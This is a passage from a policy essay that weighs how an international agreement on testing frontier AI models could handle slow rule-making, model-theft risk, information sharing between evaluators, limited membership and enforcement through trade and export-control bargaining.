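
The record so far supports the objection that international rules will be too slow. NAAIMES took 20 months from its founding to complete guidance on the simplest kind of evaluation. Nine months after the United States and the EU promised a cybersecurity agreement, industry was still asking them to begin work on it. The German Marshall Fund considers existing multilateral export-control regimes too slow for AI because they work by consensus and take a long time to update their lists.

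An agreement can avoid some of this delay by setting only the procedure and leaving thresholds and test methods to the institutes. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that regulators revise computing thresholds as often as every couple of months, which no treaty conference could do. Some practices also spread without an agreement. For example, Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's evaluation tools.

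The risk of leaks is a better argument against sharing models than against sharing results. Each institute that receives a model gives thieves another target, though developers are vulnerable too. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. An agreement should therefore set security requirements for developers as well as evaluators. The requirements for evaluators could build on AISI's new controls and Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*.

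Most members would not need any access to the model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's institute on the website of the country's innovation department (ISED), considers what evaluators can safely tell others. It favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would let evaluators withhold details such as jailbreak techniques and test questions about weapons.

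Membership is a harder problem. NAAIMES represents 35 of the UN's 193 member states, counting all 27 EU countries, and Kenya is the only one in Africa. China's absence matters most for testing, because China develops more of the leading models than any country except the United States. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal for regional institutes to support countries that cannot afford their own. These would help with expertise but would still need access to the models. A small group of countries could reach an agreement sooner than the whole UN, but others would need to be able to join later and receive warnings in the meantime.

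Enforcement is the weakest part of every design except the EU's, and the EU's powers apply only in its own market. NAAIMES has no sanctions, and the treaty would depend on governments to restrain their own companies. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. One proposal they review, by Trager and others, would have an international body certify countries that meet the standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

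Threatening the United States with exclusion would be risky for countries that depend on its models, and Washington could retaliate. Allies could instead offer to cooperate on American export controls on frontier AI in return for guaranteed testing rights and a strict limit on delays. The German Marshall Fund points out that these controls will not work without countries such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which have crucial roles in making AI chips. Each side could then withhold something the other needs, which is a stronger incentive than any of the voluntary arrangements provides.
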